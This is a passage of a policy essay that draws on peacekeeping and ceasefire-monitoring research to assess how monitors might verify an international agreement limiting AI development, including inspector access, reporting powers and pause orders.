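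Researchers now have far more cases than the 48 on Fortna's list. Verjee cites a count of 2,107 ceasefires worldwide between 1989 and 2018, about a third of which had formal provisions for monitoring. With more cases, a handful of wars is less likely to decide the result. The selection problem remains, though, because parties that agree on monitors may be more serious about the ceasefire in other ways too. Formal provisions also don't guarantee monitoring, since some agreements call for monitors who never deploy.

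A longer ceasefire isn't necessarily a permanent one. Verjee notes that most ceasefires eventually fail, if failure means that the conflict returns.

### The Football War

El Salvador and Honduras fought a short war in July 1969, after football riots worsened an older dispute. The Organization of American States (OAS) sent 33 military observers to watch the ceasefire and El Salvador's withdrawal. Within six months it had pulled out all but two. Clashes broke out again, the observers returned, and the border quietened. By December 1971 the OAS had ended the mission, although both governments had asked it to continue. Serious fighting erupted in 1976 and the observers went back. This time some stayed until the dispute went to the International Court of Justice.

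According to Fortna, the OAS sent observers when matters got worse, which is the selection effect, and the border was calmer while they were there. Comparing the periods with and without observers is attractive because the two countries had the same border and the same history throughout, so these can't explain why the fighting came and went.

A sceptic could reply that the pattern would appear even if observers had no effect. If the OAS sends observers at the worst moments and recalls them at the quietest, conditions will tend to improve after they arrive and worsen after they leave, because extremes don't last. The 1976 fighting also came more than four years after the observers left, which is a long time for their absence to take effect.

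However, the reason for the departures makes the case stronger than that. The head of the OAS, Galo Plaza, had worked on UN missions in Lebanon and Cyprus and was determined to avoid another that lasted for years. In 1971 the observers left because of OAS policy, against the wishes of both governments. Nobody can therefore explain the later fighting by saying that one side expelled the observers in order to attack. This is about as close as Fortna's cases come to the random variation that an instrument would provide, though it is only one case.

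She also compares neighbouring borders. After the Suez war of 1956, UN troops patrolled Egypt's border with Israel, which stayed largely quiet until they left in 1967. Israel's borders with Syria and Jordan had no such force and saw many more clashes. The borders weren't identical, since Jordan had more Palestinian refugees. The UN troops could also arrest people who crossed illegally, while unarmed monitors could only have reported them.

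Some critics argue that peacekeepers, by preventing fighting, remove the pressure to settle the underlying dispute. People often apply this argument to Cyprus. Fortna offers the peace between Egypt and Israel as a counterexample. UN troops kept the Sinai calm after the 1973 war, and she finds it hard to imagine the Egyptian president visiting Jerusalem, or the Camp David talks taking place, amid serious clashes. One success can't show how often the critics are right, but it shows that a watched ceasefire can lead to a settlement.

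### How monitoring can provoke violations

Verjee saw monitoring fail in South Sudan's civil war, where he advised the mediators and later worked with the ceasefire monitors until the government expelled him. He argues that researchers overlook how armed groups respond to being watched, because they treat monitoring as either present or absent. Some of those responses, he says, are violations that would not have happened without the monitors. He does not try to refute the finding that monitored ceasefires generally last longer.

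He studied what monitors write, say and film, drawing on more than 100 interviews, mostly with former monitors, and on archives and documents about missions in Kosovo, South Sudan, Sri Lanka and Ukraine. His general account of how monitoring leads to violations is a theoretical argument with no case studies of its own, and he doesn't claim to know how common such violations are. He describes four ways monitoring leads to them.

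Monitors can give the parties to a ceasefire a way to signal through violence. A party that wants to show its resolve can damage one of the monitors' cameras, or stage a violation where they are sure to see it, and rely on their report to convey the message. Without monitors, it would have to confront its enemy directly and risk retaliation. Verjee points out that accurate information can also confirm that an enemy is not to be trusted, although researchers usually assume that better communication calms enemies down.

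A party can also use violations to influence how monitors operate. Monitors go where incidents happen, so a party can partly control where they go by causing incidents. To keep attention off its heavy weapons, it could occupy monitors with rifle fire elsewhere or cause incidents that change the hours they work. If the monitors report to peace negotiators, a neglected faction can use a burst of fighting to show that it still matters.

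A party can also violate a ceasefire to test what monitors can detect. It often doesn't know how much they can see, especially when a mission is new or has just acquired better equipment. It can find out by firing a particular weapon in a particular place and checking whether the next report mentions it. The party may be planning to cheat, or it may want to know whether its enemy could get away with the same thing. A commander might also want to show unruly subordinates that the monitors will catch them.

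Finally, a party may commit a small violation to find out whether other governments will penalise it or merely express concern. If nothing happens, a larger violation starts to seem worth the risk.

A ceasefire can fail by any of these routes even if neither party wants to resume the war. This matters because violations are usually taken as evidence that the violator was never committed to the ceasefire. Negotiators who assume bad faith may abandon an agreement that the other side was only testing.

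There is some direct evidence, but not much. Verjee cites reports that some violations in Sri Lanka and Ukraine had motives of this kind. One of his sources is Conciliation Resources' *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021), which grew out of workshops with monitors, officials and parties to conflicts. In a separate article on cameras and drones in eastern Ukraine, based on 52 interviews and written exchanges with former monitors, Verjee describes parties testing how sophisticated the surveillance was. The equipment also gave them another target, and shooting at a drone is less serious than shooting at a foreign observer. Fighters who learned to defeat the monitors' drones might also later use the same skills against their enemies. Monitors can reliably report that someone shot at a drone, but their accounts of why are much less reliable.

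### Reports without consequences in Ukraine

The mission in Ukraine shows what can happen when monitors detect violations and nobody acts on them. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body, sent monitors in 2014. They watched the ceasefires in the 2014 and 2015 Minsk agreements, which were supposed to end the fighting between Ukraine and Russian-backed separatists in the east. By the time the mission suspended its monitoring in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, it had published at least 2,887 reports, about one a day.

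No ceasefire mission had ever used more advanced technology. Verjee and Sticher found that drones and cameras let the monitors see more but had little effect on whether the parties complied. Verjee concludes that even very good equipment may achieve little if outside governments can't or won't respond to what it reveals. A former official told him that the parties took the monitors' reports seriously enough to argue about the contents, but a party can dispute a report and still break the ceasefire.

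In February 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, complained at the White House that Russia had repeatedly broken its Minsk commitments. Verjee and Sticher observe in *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* that nobody at the meeting discussed the monitors who had overseen the Minsk ceasefires. They still think an international mission could strengthen a new ceasefire if all the parties learn from the old one.

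Ukraine shows that detecting violations does not necessarily deter them. The monitors may still have helped, since nobody knows how much fighting there would have been without them. In the simple game between two AI developers, cheating likewise stops being worthwhile only because the rival goes back to racing once monitors report it. If the rival did nothing, a developer that cheated would still get 5 instead of 3, even if the monitors caught it every time.

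In 1965 Pakistan sent guerrillas across the ceasefire line in Kashmir instead of invading openly, which Fortna thinks was partly to avoid looking like the aggressor. UN observers reported the incursion to headquarters in New York. Secretary-General U Thant drafted a report on the violation but decided not to publish it after Pakistan objected, because he thought that blaming either side would make it harder to stop the fighting. The world initially condemned India, which had been the first to attack openly across the line. The observers' presence seems to have changed the form of the attack without preventing it, and their accurate reporting did Pakistan little harm.

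### How both findings can be true

Monitors can provoke some violations and still make a ceasefire safer overall. For example, a ceasefire might have a 10% risk of collapse each month without monitors. If monitors remove nine percentage points of that risk by settling accidents and calming suspicions, but add one point because the parties start testing them, the risk falls to 2%. The hazard ratio is 0.2, but half of the remaining risk comes from the monitors. A study that reports only the average effect would not show this. If the mission could discourage the tests without losing its other benefits, it could halve the risk again.

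The two kinds of research also count different things. Fortna recorded a failure only when fighting grew into another full-scale war. Fighting between Ethiopia and Somalia in 1987 killed about 300 people, too few to count, and the 1976 clashes between El Salvador and Honduras didn't count either. A shot at a drone is far below this threshold, so monitoring could increase small violations while reducing the number of wars.

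Monitors record incidents that would otherwise go uncounted, so a monitored ceasefire will look more violent in the records than an equally violent one without observers. A long list of violations therefore doesn't prove that a monitored ceasefire is going badly, and anyone who judged monitoring by its own reports would probably undervalue it.

### What testing might look like under an AI agreement

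Under an AI agreement, a test of the monitors would probably look like a clerical error. A developer could leave a few dozen chips off an inventory, switch off a camera for an hour of maintenance, or let a training run go slightly over the cap. It could then see whether the monitors noticed, how long they took, and whether the rival government responded. Such a test would have milder consequences than a test of ceasefire monitors, because nobody gets hurt and the developer can apologise if it is caught, but it would still be dangerous, since the rival couldn't easily tell it from the start of a serious breach. Monitors could make tests less informative by varying what they check and when, but they would have to follow up small discrepancies, or developers would learn that small discrepancies are safe. The agreement could also give governments a legitimate way to test the monitors. Each government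 could arrange with the head of the mission to plant a few errors in its own records, and so find out how good the monitors were without breaking the limit.

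## Does a stronger mandate make monitors more effective?

If the parties to an agreement test the monitors or ignore their reports, one response is to strengthen the mission by giving it wider legal powers, more people or weapons, or more freedom to publish. A mission can have some of these without the others. The monitors in Ukraine were free to publish, but they had no weapons and couldn't order anyone to stop firing. In Lebanon in 1982, UN peacekeepers had weapons, but Fortna notes that they could do little except count the Israeli tanks that drove past them.

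### How well each type of mission did

Fortna sorts the missions in her study of civil wars into four types. Observer missions are usually small groups of unarmed monitors. Traditional missions have lightly armed troops, who may normally use force only in self-defence. Multidimensional missions add a large civilian staff, who may monitor elections, train police or even run the country for a while. These three types depend on the parties' consent. Enforcement missions are generally larger and better armed, and they don't necessarily need consent, because the UN Charter allows the Security Council to impose peace by force.

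The table shows the hazard ratio for each type compared with having no peacekeepers. The brackets contain the range of plausible values, based on her margins of error.

| Type of mission | 1947–1999 | 1989–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.20 (0.06–0.7) | 0.19 (0.02–1.8) |
| Traditional | 0.46 (0.13–1.6) | 0.14 (0.02–1.1) |
| Multidimensional | 0.72 (0.2–2.5) | 0.47 (0.1–1.9) |
| Enforcement | 1.88 (0.5–7) | 0.57 (0.1–4) |

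Over the whole period, missions with more power did worse. The risk of another war was 80% lower with observers but 88% higher with an enforcement mission. After 1989, every type of mission lowered the estimated risk, and traditional missions did slightly better than observers.

Of the eight estimates, only the whole-period one for observers and the post-1989 one for traditional missions are statistically significant on their own, and the second passes only a lenient test. Fortna also tested the four types together for the years after 1989, and found that results this strong would occur only about 1.5% of the time if peacekeeping had no effect. That is good evidence that missions helped, but it doesn't show which type helped most. The whole-period ranges for observers and enforcement missions barely overlap, so the difference between them is probably real. After 1989 the ranges overlap so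 much that the order could easily be due to chance.

The figures for observers also depend on very few cases. Only eight of the 115 spells of peace had observers alone, and two of those eight failed. Of the seven after 1989, only the one in Angola failed, when war resumed in October 1992. One more failure would have given observers the same raw failure rate as multidimensional missions. A later peace in Angola, with lightly armed peacekeepers, also failed, but it lasted four years, compared with sixteen months for the earlier one.

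Wider powers might bring benefits that outlast a mission, since the police it trains stay after it leaves. When Fortna credited missions with peace that held after they left, the ratio for multidimensional missions fell to 0.33 for the whole period and 0.16 after 1989. But the ratios for observers also fell, to 0.12 and 0.06, so observers still did better.

Enforcement missions may appear less effective because they were sent to the hardest cases. All of them followed wars with at least three factions, and they were somewhat more likely after very deadly wars. Fortna's model controls for both factors but not for the parties' willingness to make peace, and an enforcement mission may be sent because the parties have agreed to nothing. Her figures are therefore weak evidence that force makes peace less stable, but better evidence that monitors don't need force to be useful.

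Her results for wars between states were similar. The risk of another war was 85% lower with unarmed monitors and 90% lower with armed peacekeepers. Only eight of those ceasefires had armed peacekeepers, so the small difference may be due to chance. Mission size made no significant difference either, although missions ranged from a few dozen observers to about 13,000 troops.

One reason may be that the size of a mission often reflects a political bargain. When Israel and Syria negotiated over the Golan Heights after their 1973 war, Israel wanted at least 3,000 troops and Syria wanted a few hundred monitors with no military role. They settled on 1,250 troops and put both "observer" and "force" in the mission's name.

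### Why later research favours larger missions

More recent evidence is more favourable to strong missions. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) studied detailed records of the personnel in UN missions after civil wars and found that war was less likely to start again when a mission had more troops. Other kinds of personnel did not have the same effect. The UN's other uniformed staff are mainly police and unarmed observers, so this finding seems to count against monitoring.

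However, Fortna compared peace with and without observers, whereas Hultman and colleagues studied what happens as numbers rise. Fifty observers could make a ceasefire much safer even if another fifty added nothing, because a report doesn't become much more credible when more people sign it. *Winning the Peace Locally*, by Ruggeri, Dorussen and Gizelis, likewise argues that monitoring and mediation need few people, unlike deterring or fighting armed groups.

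One study divided eight African countries into squares about 50 kilometres across and compared those that had UN bases with those that did not. Local fighting ended sooner where there were peacekeepers, even in modest numbers, and larger numbers shortened it further. It was less clear whether peacekeepers prevented new outbreaks, which is closer to what AI monitors would have to do.

The largest claims for strong mandates come from a simulation. In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård (2019) estimated how missions affect civil conflict at every stage from outbreak to recurrence. They then simulated what would have happened if the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates between 2001 and 2013, about $15 billion a year. They estimated that major armed conflict would have fallen by up to two thirds compared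 with a world without peacekeepers. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's article *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This*, an ambitious policy would have left two or three major conflicts in 2013 instead of six.

Those missions never existed, so the forecast assumes that strong missions would work as well in wars the UN avoided as in wars where it sent such missions. The scenario also combines more money with stronger powers, so it is a poor guide to what stronger powers would achieve alone.

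The kind of conflict probably explains much of the disagreement. After a war between states, each government usually controls its own army. After a civil war, leaders may not control every armed group on their side, and some of those groups may profit from more fighting. A battalion might restrain a militia that answers to nobody, but a critical report won't. Fortna also asked only whether an existing peace lasted, while Hegre and colleagues included wars still under way, in which troops might stop a battle that observers could only report.

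An AI agreement between the United States and China would be more like a peace between states than a civil war settlement. Both governments would have consented to it, and there would be no fighting to stop. If a company disobeyed, its own government could send in the police, so foreign troops would be unnecessary, and neither government would accept them anyway. Fortna's results for unarmed monitors between states are therefore a better guide to monitoring AI than studies of troop numbers in civil wars.

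The reason Hultman and colleagues give for their result is harder to dismiss. They think troops help because they can defend the peace, which makes it safer for each side to rely on the other's promises. Monitors can warn a developer that its rival is cheating, but they can't protect it from the consequences. A developer that can resume training within days has little need of that protection, but one that has given up its chips under the agreement is as exposed as a rebel group that has handed in its weapons.

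### What secrecy did in Kashmir

The UN observers in Kashmir could investigate a complaint and rule that one side had broken the ceasefire, but they had little freedom to make their findings public. Dawson (1987), in *The United Nations Military Observer Group in India and Pakistan (UNMOGIP) 1948-1965*, reconstructed their work from the UN's archives. The chief observer, the Australian general Robert Nimmo, sent regular confidential reports to New York, and the UN seldom, if ever, showed them even to members of the Security Council.

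In the summer of 1965 this secrecy gave the UN something to bargain with. Indian troops had crossed the ceasefire line near Kargil in May and captured three Pakistani posts. Nimmo asked India several times to withdraw them, without success. In June Secretary-General U Thant planned to report this to the Security Council. India agreed to withdraw after he assured it that no report would be necessary if it restored the line, and its troops had left by 7 July. India had also asked for observers to protect an important road in the area, and Nimmo posted some there permanently, so the threat of a report was not its only reason to withdraw. But it had ignored Nimmo's requests until U Thant planned the report.

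Pakistan's guerrillas began crossing the ceasefire line in Kashmir in large numbers on 5 August 1965. Ten days later India recaptured the posts near Kargil. The UN observers received 1,151 complaints that month, compared with 440 in July. On 17 August UN Secretary-General U Thant showed both governments a draft statement saying that trained, armed men had taken part in raids on the Indian side of the line, and that many of them had come from the Pakistani side. The draft also called on India to leave the posts again. India disliked parts of the draft but agreed to its release. Pakistan objected strongly, and U Thant shelved it.

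Dawson's account shows that this was a delay of about two and a half weeks, although Fortna presents it as a decision to keep quiet. U Thant sent the Council's members a confidential memorandum on 31 August and published the main findings in a report dated 3 September. The dispute over publication continued to the end. The CIA's *Situation in Kashmir*, a bulletin from those days, records that India was demanding the release of the observers' findings and Pakistan strongly opposed it.

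By then the findings could do little good. Pakistani tanks had crossed the ceasefire line on 1 September, and Indian troops attacked across the international border near Lahore on 6 September.

The delay can't have encouraged the original infiltration, which came first. The UN's habit of secrecy might have, since Pakistan had reason to expect that whatever the observers saw would remain confidential. It is much less certain that a statement on 17 August would have prevented the tank attack. Pakistan was already ignoring Nimmo's requests to stop its shelling, so another rebuke might have made no difference. But Pakistan had worked hard to prevent publicity, so it probably cared about it.

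U Thant also had a weaker case than his draft implied. The raiders generally wore no uniforms, and most of the weapons they left behind had their markings scratched off. The observers usually couldn't confirm who the raiders were or see them cross the line. If he had published early, he would have accused a government largely on circumstantial evidence. Monitors at an AI site could face the same choice if they found suspicious gaps in the operator's records but not the forbidden training run itself.

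The UN avoided blaming Pakistan in order to appear impartial, and Fortna argues that this led India to conclude that it couldn't rely on the UN at all. This is probably partly true, but Dawson's chronology suggests that the damage was limited. India stopped cooperating with the observers only after its next war with Pakistan, in 1971, when it argued that the two countries had agreed to settle their disputes by themselves. Fortna also gives other reasons for India's wariness, including its reluctance to hold a promised vote on Kashmir's future.

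Publicity has worked better elsewhere. Ruggeri and colleagues repeat two examples from the political scientist Dan Lindley. In 1989, before an election in Namibia, the UN mission reported on the radio that political intimidation was widespread in the north, and the intimidation subsided. In Kosovo in 2002, the arrest of former guerrillas set off violent protests, which stopped at once when UN officials showed on television that the men had tortured fellow Albanians. Both missions spoke directly to the people whose behaviour they wanted to change, or to their neighbours and voters. Pakistan's leaders already knew what their guerrillas were doing, so a UN statement could influence them only through the reactions of other governments.

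### Which powers should AI monitors have?

An AI agreement could give monitors four powers, each more demanding than the last: to observe, to report to the governments that signed the agreement, to publish, and to order a pause.

Monitors who could observe but not report would be of little use to a rival developer, which would never learn whether they had found a forbidden training run. Peacekeeping studies can't show how well observation works without reporting, because UN observers reported what they saw.

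Fortna's results apply most directly to monitors who report to the parties. The UN observers in Kashmir mainly investigated complaints and told both armies what they had found. In 1965 they warned India that Pakistan was preparing for war, although such warnings were unusual. Reporting to the parties also suits AI because nobody else needs to see the findings. If monitors at AI sites reduce the risk that an agreement collapses by roughly as much as monitors on ceasefire lines seem to, most of the benefit may come from this fairly modest power.

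The case for letting monitors publish is less clear. The evidence consists of individual episodes, including Namibia's success and Ukraine, where thousands of reports changed little. Kashmir suggests that the rules for publishing matter as much as the power to publish. U Thant could offer silence in return for India's withdrawal because he was free to decide whether to publish, but that freedom also exposed him to pressure from Pakistan in August. A mandate could keep the incentive to comply and remove most of the pressure by setting a deadline. Monitors would report a breach to both governments at once and publish it after, say, fourteen days unless the developer had corrected it. Nobody at the mission would then have to decide whether to embarrass a powerful government.

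Either kind of report will have more effect if something valuable depends on it. *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?* (2022) argues that outsiders commonly make political, economic and legal benefits conditional on the parties keeping to a peace process. An AI agreement could do the same by allowing a country to import advanced chips only while its developers have a clean record. The monitors would then not need the power to punish anyone, but the rival government might be tempted to dispute good reports so that it could withhold the chips.

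The record of peacekeeping shows almost nothing about what would happen if monitors could order a developer to pause. Enforcement missions are a poor comparison, because they had soldiers to back up their demands and usually faced several armed factions. Nimmo's experience is a closer comparison. He told India to leave the posts near Kargil and told Pakistan to stop shelling, and both ignored him. A pause order would likewise work only if the host obeyed, unless the agreement also required controls in the chips that let monitors stop a run themselves.

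The power could still be valuable, because it is the only one of the four that might stop a cheating developer from building a lead. In the simple game between two developers, a prompt pause that wiped out a modest lead could cut the share of cheats that monitors must catch from 67% to 50%. Even an unenforceable order would have some use, because a developer that kept its chips running after being told to stop would be openly defying the agreement, whereas the two governments might argue for weeks about whether a log file showed a forbidden run.

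The main danger is abuse, because inspectors from the rival state would have a reason to order pauses whether or not they suspected anything. This power would be safer with a neutral body, and the mandate could limit how often and for how long that body might use it. If a training run used 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, a mistaken three-day pause would waste about $14 million of computing. A frontier developer could afford that, and the parties could agree to refund it.

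## What happens when the host stops cooperating?

Monitors lose all their mandated powers if the host tells them to leave. In May 1967 Egypt expelled the United Nations force that had patrolled its border with Israel for more than ten years. The order to withdraw came about two days after the first demand.

The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967) says that late on 16 May an Egyptian officer handed the force's commander a letter asking him to pull his troops off the border immediately, for their own safety. The commander replied that he took orders only from New York. There, Secretary-General U Thant told Egypt's ambassador that Egypt was entitled to withdraw its consent, but that its government had to ask him directly. He would treat a request to leave the border temporarily, or to leave part of it, as a request to leave altogether, because the force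 could not step aside to let the two sides fight.

Egyptian troops began taking over UN posts before the formal request for the UN force to withdraw reached U Thant. On 17 May they occupied a UN observation post and moved past UN camps towards the border. On 18 May they forced UN soldiers out of other posts, and officers who came to take over one camp demanded an answer within fifteen minutes. U Thant received the formal request at noon that day and ordered the withdrawal in the evening.

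Critics blamed the crisis on how quickly U Thant withdrew the UN force. In the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General*, written after he visited Cairo later that month, he answered that the force had worked as a buffer only because Egypt's army had voluntarily stayed out of the border zone. Once the army moved in, the force could no longer do its job. He argued that if he had delayed, its soldiers would have been in danger and the countries that had lent them would have taken them home.

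AI monitors would be even easier to remove, since a guard at the door could keep them out. An agreement could require a host to give, say, sixty days' notice before ending a mission. The host could still lock monitors out sooner, but it would be openly breaking the agreement.

Egypt could end the mission, but not secretly. According to Fortna, Israel took the expulsion as a sign that Egypt was about to attack, and attacked first. She adds that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, would hardly have asked the force to leave unless it was in his way.

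Egypt's expulsion of the UN force was easy to notice but hard to interpret. Nasser acted partly because other Arabs accused him of needing UN protection, and he assured U Thant in Cairo that Egypt would not attack first. Egypt had by then also restricted shipping through the Strait of Tiran, which Israel said it would treat as a cause for war, so nobody can tell how Israel would have reacted to the expulsion alone.

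Accurate information from neutral observers did not prevent the crisis. Fortna notes that the Soviet Union had wrongly reported that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. On 17 May U Thant told Egypt that UN observers had seen no worrying troop movements along any of the lines. Egypt formally asked the UN to withdraw its force the next day.

A government that expelled AI monitors would alert its rival in the same way. The rival might go back to racing even if the host had no secret training run and had acted out of anger over a spying case.

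### Cutting access without withdrawing consent

A host can avoid sending such a signal by cutting the monitors' access without withdrawing its consent. U Thant had recognised this too, writing on 19 May that United Nations missions depended on the cooperation and goodwill of the local authorities as well as their consent.

In *Access Denied* (2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, Rahn argues that host governments cut access deliberately. They want the legitimacy a mission brings and its monitoring of rebels, so they let it stay but keep it away from places where it would embarrass them. Earlier researchers, among them Allard Duursma, Sara Lindberg Bromley and Aditi Gorur, put more weight on the quality of consent, which may be partial or may weaken over time. Better relations with the host may restore access if consent has weakened, but they won't help much if the host is hiding something. In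 that case, an agreement has to leave the host worse off for restricting access.

Eritrea restricted a UN monitoring mission until it could no longer function. The UN sent the mission in 2000 to watch the ceasefire between Eritrea and Ethiopia. Within seven months the mission had recorded 113 restrictions on its movement by Eritrea and 30 by Ethiopia, including roadblocks and refused flights. Eritrea went on to ban night patrols and direct flights, and at one stage it turned peacekeepers away 10 to 12 times a day. It also kept them out of military zones where its troops were reportedly on the move. The Security Council closed the mission in 2008. The two countries had not gone back to war by then, so losing access did not by itself end the peace, but it meant neither side could learn much from the monitors.

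In Sudan, the government imposed more than 4,000 restrictions on peacekeepers' movements without formally withdrawing its consent. Critics also accused the peacekeepers there of censoring their own reports on human rights abuses. A mission that needs the host's permission to patrol has a reason to soften its reports about the host. A peacekeeping official in South Sudan said that after a report the government disliked, supplies stopped, visas failed to arrive and access became extremely difficult, usually for a few months.

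Mali first restricted the UN peacekeeping mission's access and later expelled it. In March 2022, Malian soldiers and foreign fighters killed more than 500 people in the village of Moura. The government refused to let peacekeepers reach the village before, during or after the attack. UN human rights investigators couldn't get in either, but they published a detailed report the following year. The government accused the UN of espionage and withdrew its consent to the mission in June 2023. *Host-Country Consent in UN Peacekeeping* (Gregory and Sharland, 2023) points out that even the mission's strongest supporters on the Security Council had to accept the decision.

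Blocking access to Moura did not keep the killings secret, because investigators could still gather evidence elsewhere. A secret training run has no survivors to interview in another town, so blocking access would hide a developer's activity better than it hid the killings by Mali's army.

### Where hosts keep peacekeepers out

Rahn tested in two ways whether hosts restrict access strategically. For the first, Rahn tracked where twelve missions put their troops in nine African countries, month by month from 2000 to 2011. All twelve missions had orders to protect civilians. Rahn divided the countries into squares about 55 kilometres across and compared areas whose ethnic groups supported rebels with areas whose groups were represented in the government.

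The odds that peacekeepers were present (the probability that they were, divided by the probability that they weren't) were about 65% lower in government areas, after allowing for differences between countries and years and for earlier killings of civilians. This fits the theory that governments steer peacekeepers towards their enemies.

But this evidence is weak, because the gap appears only after statistical adjustments. In the raw figures, peacekeepers were present in 5.3% of the monthly records for government areas and 5.5% of those for rebel areas. Missions may also have their own reasons for choosing rebel areas, because ceasefires there need monitoring. Rahn doesn't claim to have shown that host governments caused the pattern.

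In a second, more direct test, Rahn and five assistants read the Secretary-General's progress reports on fifteen missions in twelve African countries from 2000 to 2023. For each month and district, they recorded whether peacekeepers reported that someone had deliberately blocked their movement. Bad weather, nearby fighting and a lack of vehicles did not count. About 20% of the monthly records contained a restriction, and in nine of the twelve countries restrictions covered the whole country at some point.

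Rahn then compared these records with data on who had killed civilians:

| Killings of civilians in the previous three months | Share of monthly district records with a restriction |
|---|---|
| None recorded | 19% |
| By rebels | 18% |
| By the government | 38% |

After the government had killed civilians, the odds of a restriction were 132% higher, controlling for population, terrain, travel time and level of development. That would raise a district's chance of a restriction from 19% to about 36%. Killings by rebels made no measurable difference. When Rahn compared districts only within the same country, or within the same country and year, the odds were 125% to 154% higher after government killings.

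The one exception is that restrictions also became more common after rebels attacked areas where the government's own ethnic groups lived. Rahn suggests that the government may want to retaliate there without witnesses. Her estimates of this increase range from 9% to 79%, so its size is very uncertain.

The contrast between governments and rebels is more convincing than either figure alone. Peacekeepers can report a blocked road only if they try to use it, and they are more likely to try after a massacre, which could help explain the main result. But they would also want to investigate massacres by rebels, and restrictions did not generally rise after those. The contrast could still be partly due to UN officials taking more trouble to report obstruction by a government than by rebels.

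The records also don't show whether a roadblock lasted a day or a month, and one vague complaint can mark a district as restricted for a full reporting period of three to six months. They leave out places where peacekeepers never asked to go because they expected a refusal. Rahn found no rise in restrictions in the three months before government killings, which suggests that governments mostly close areas afterwards. But Mali closed Moura beforehand, and monthly data can't show what a government did in the last few days before an attack.

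Hanne Fjelde, Lisa Hultman and Desirée Nilsson found in 2019 that peacekeepers reduced rebel attacks on civilians but had no effect on attacks by governments. Rahn's findings may explain the difference, since peacekeepers can hardly restrain a government in places it doesn't let them enter.

Restrictions also became more likely as missions aged. Other things being equal, the odds of a restriction rose by 2.4% with each month since a mission began and by 6.4% with each month closer to its end. The second effect alone would roughly double the odds over a mission's last year. If AI monitoring followed the same course, monitors would have their best access in the early years and might lose it just as the AI race neared its finish and secret work became most valuable.

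In the simple game between two developers, monitors had to catch at least half of all cheats. Suppose they would catch 60% with full access, but the host closes a quarter of the site. If the host cheated in random places, monitors would still catch 45%, slightly below the required half. But the host can close the rooms where it plans to cheat, and monitors would catch almost nothing there.

### Do powerful states accept monitors?

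Egypt, Eritrea and Mali are much weaker than the United States or China, and weak states may be more willing to admit monitors. Fortna found that consent-based missions rarely went to countries with large armies after civil wars. Earlier research reviewed by Rahn suggests that a government with a weak army may invite peacekeepers because rebels won't otherwise trust its promises, and that governments need this trust less when their armies are strong.

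The United States and China are therefore unlikely to accept foreign monitors as help with a domestic problem, such as regulating their own AI companies. They have more reason to accept monitors as part of an agreement with each other, because military strength doesn't make a promise about AI believable. Each government would need the other's trust, as a weak government needs the trust of rebels.

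Fortna's study of wars between states is more encouraging at first sight. A permanent member of the Security Council had fought in 17 of her 48 cases. She found no significant difference overall between these wars and the others in how often UN missions followed, even though permanent members can veto them. Armed peacekeepers were more likely than unarmed monitors when a permanent member was involved. The force that Egypt expelled in 1967 had arrived after the Suez war, partly so that Britain and France could withdraw without losing face.

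But that force was stationed in Egypt, and nobody proposed stationing it in Britain or France. The foreign monitors who followed the wars in Korea and Vietnam also worked in those countries, not in the United States. China fought India and Vietnam across its own borders, and no peacekeepers went to either border afterwards. Fortna's finding shows that great powers will tolerate monitors after their wars, but it is little evidence that they will host them. For AI, this suggests that the United States and China might agree more easily to monitors at datacentres in third countries than at their own laboratories.

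The missile factories are a better precedent for hosting monitors at home, because the two superpowers each admitted the other's inspectors. Sinai lacked this reciprocity, since Israel never allowed the UN force on its side of the border. U Thant observed that a force on both sides might still have served as a buffer after Egypt withdrew its consent. If monitors worked in both the United States and China, a government that restricted them would risk losing its ability to monitor its rival. But reciprocity could also speed up a collapse if each side responded to new restrictions by imposing its own.

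### The two hosts of an AI site

An AI site has two hosts that could shut monitors out: the government, which controls entry to the country, and the company, which controls entry to the building. A datacentre may have a third if the developer rents its computers from another firm.

Gregory and Sharland list the usual ways of obstructing peacekeepers, including restrictions on movement, delayed or refused visas, undue taxes and fines, and bureaucratic hurdles. A government could use most of these against AI monitors. It could also refuse security clearances, hold measuring equipment at customs, or declare that part of a laboratory does secret military work. It might bar only the best monitors, as Iran barred several experienced nuclear inspectors in 2023. Few engineers can judge what a large computing cluster is doing, so a mission that lost five of them might detect very little, even if the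 rest of its staff stayed.

A company could also obstruct monitors in subtler ways. It could insist on escorts and then have none available, ban the monitors' laptops, or require a week's notice for each visit or a separate badge for each new room. It could also refuse to show code or activity logs on the grounds that they contain trade secrets or customers' private data. Many of these rules would be reasonable, since datacentres contain dangerous electrical equipment and laboratories have good reason to fear theft. That also makes them good cover for a developer with something to hide, which could apply them more strictly when it needs to.

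When both a government and a company host the inspectors, each can blame the other for a refusal. The US government might say that it wants to admit Chinese inspectors but can't override a company's legal rights without going to court. China would have no way of knowing how hard the US government was trying. American officials would probably assume that any refusal by a Chinese company came from Beijing, even if a nervous site manager had acted alone.

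The two hosts may also want different things. A company might welcome monitors who could confirm that it was keeping its promises, while its government kept them out to protect military work. Or a government might want the agreement to last while a company wanted to get ahead. The second case would be easier for monitors than the obstruction peacekeepers faced in Sudan or Mali, because the monitors could ask the government to overrule the company. When a national army blocked a patrol, peacekeepers could appeal only to the government the army served.

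An agreement could largely prevent the hosts from blaming each other by making each government answerable for every refusal on its territory, whoever caused it. Governments would then have a reason to pass laws that made access for monitors a condition of running a large AI cluster. But one stubborn company could put its whole country in breach. That risk would be smaller if the government had a few days to restore access before the refusal counted against it.

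### What a refusal reveals

Monitors who are refused entry to a room can still report it, and an agreement could require them to report every refusal. They would log each request, the time, the reason the host gave and how long the delay lasted, and both governments would receive the log the same day.

The UN mission in Eritrea shows why monitors should record obstruction when it happens. The mission's head said in a final report that Eritrea had restricted it "since early 2004", but the mission's earlier reports described restrictions in 2001. The Security Council did not act decisively until 2008. Gregory and Sharland recommend that the UN set rules for which obstructions its officials must bring to the Council immediately, and describe individual incidents in its regular reports.

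Refusals can be informative because a host with nothing to hide loses less by letting monitors in. In a rough check using Rahn's data, the government had recently killed civilians in about 5% of monthly records for districts with a restriction, compared with 2% for districts without one. The true difference may be larger, since killings in closed areas are less likely to be recorded.

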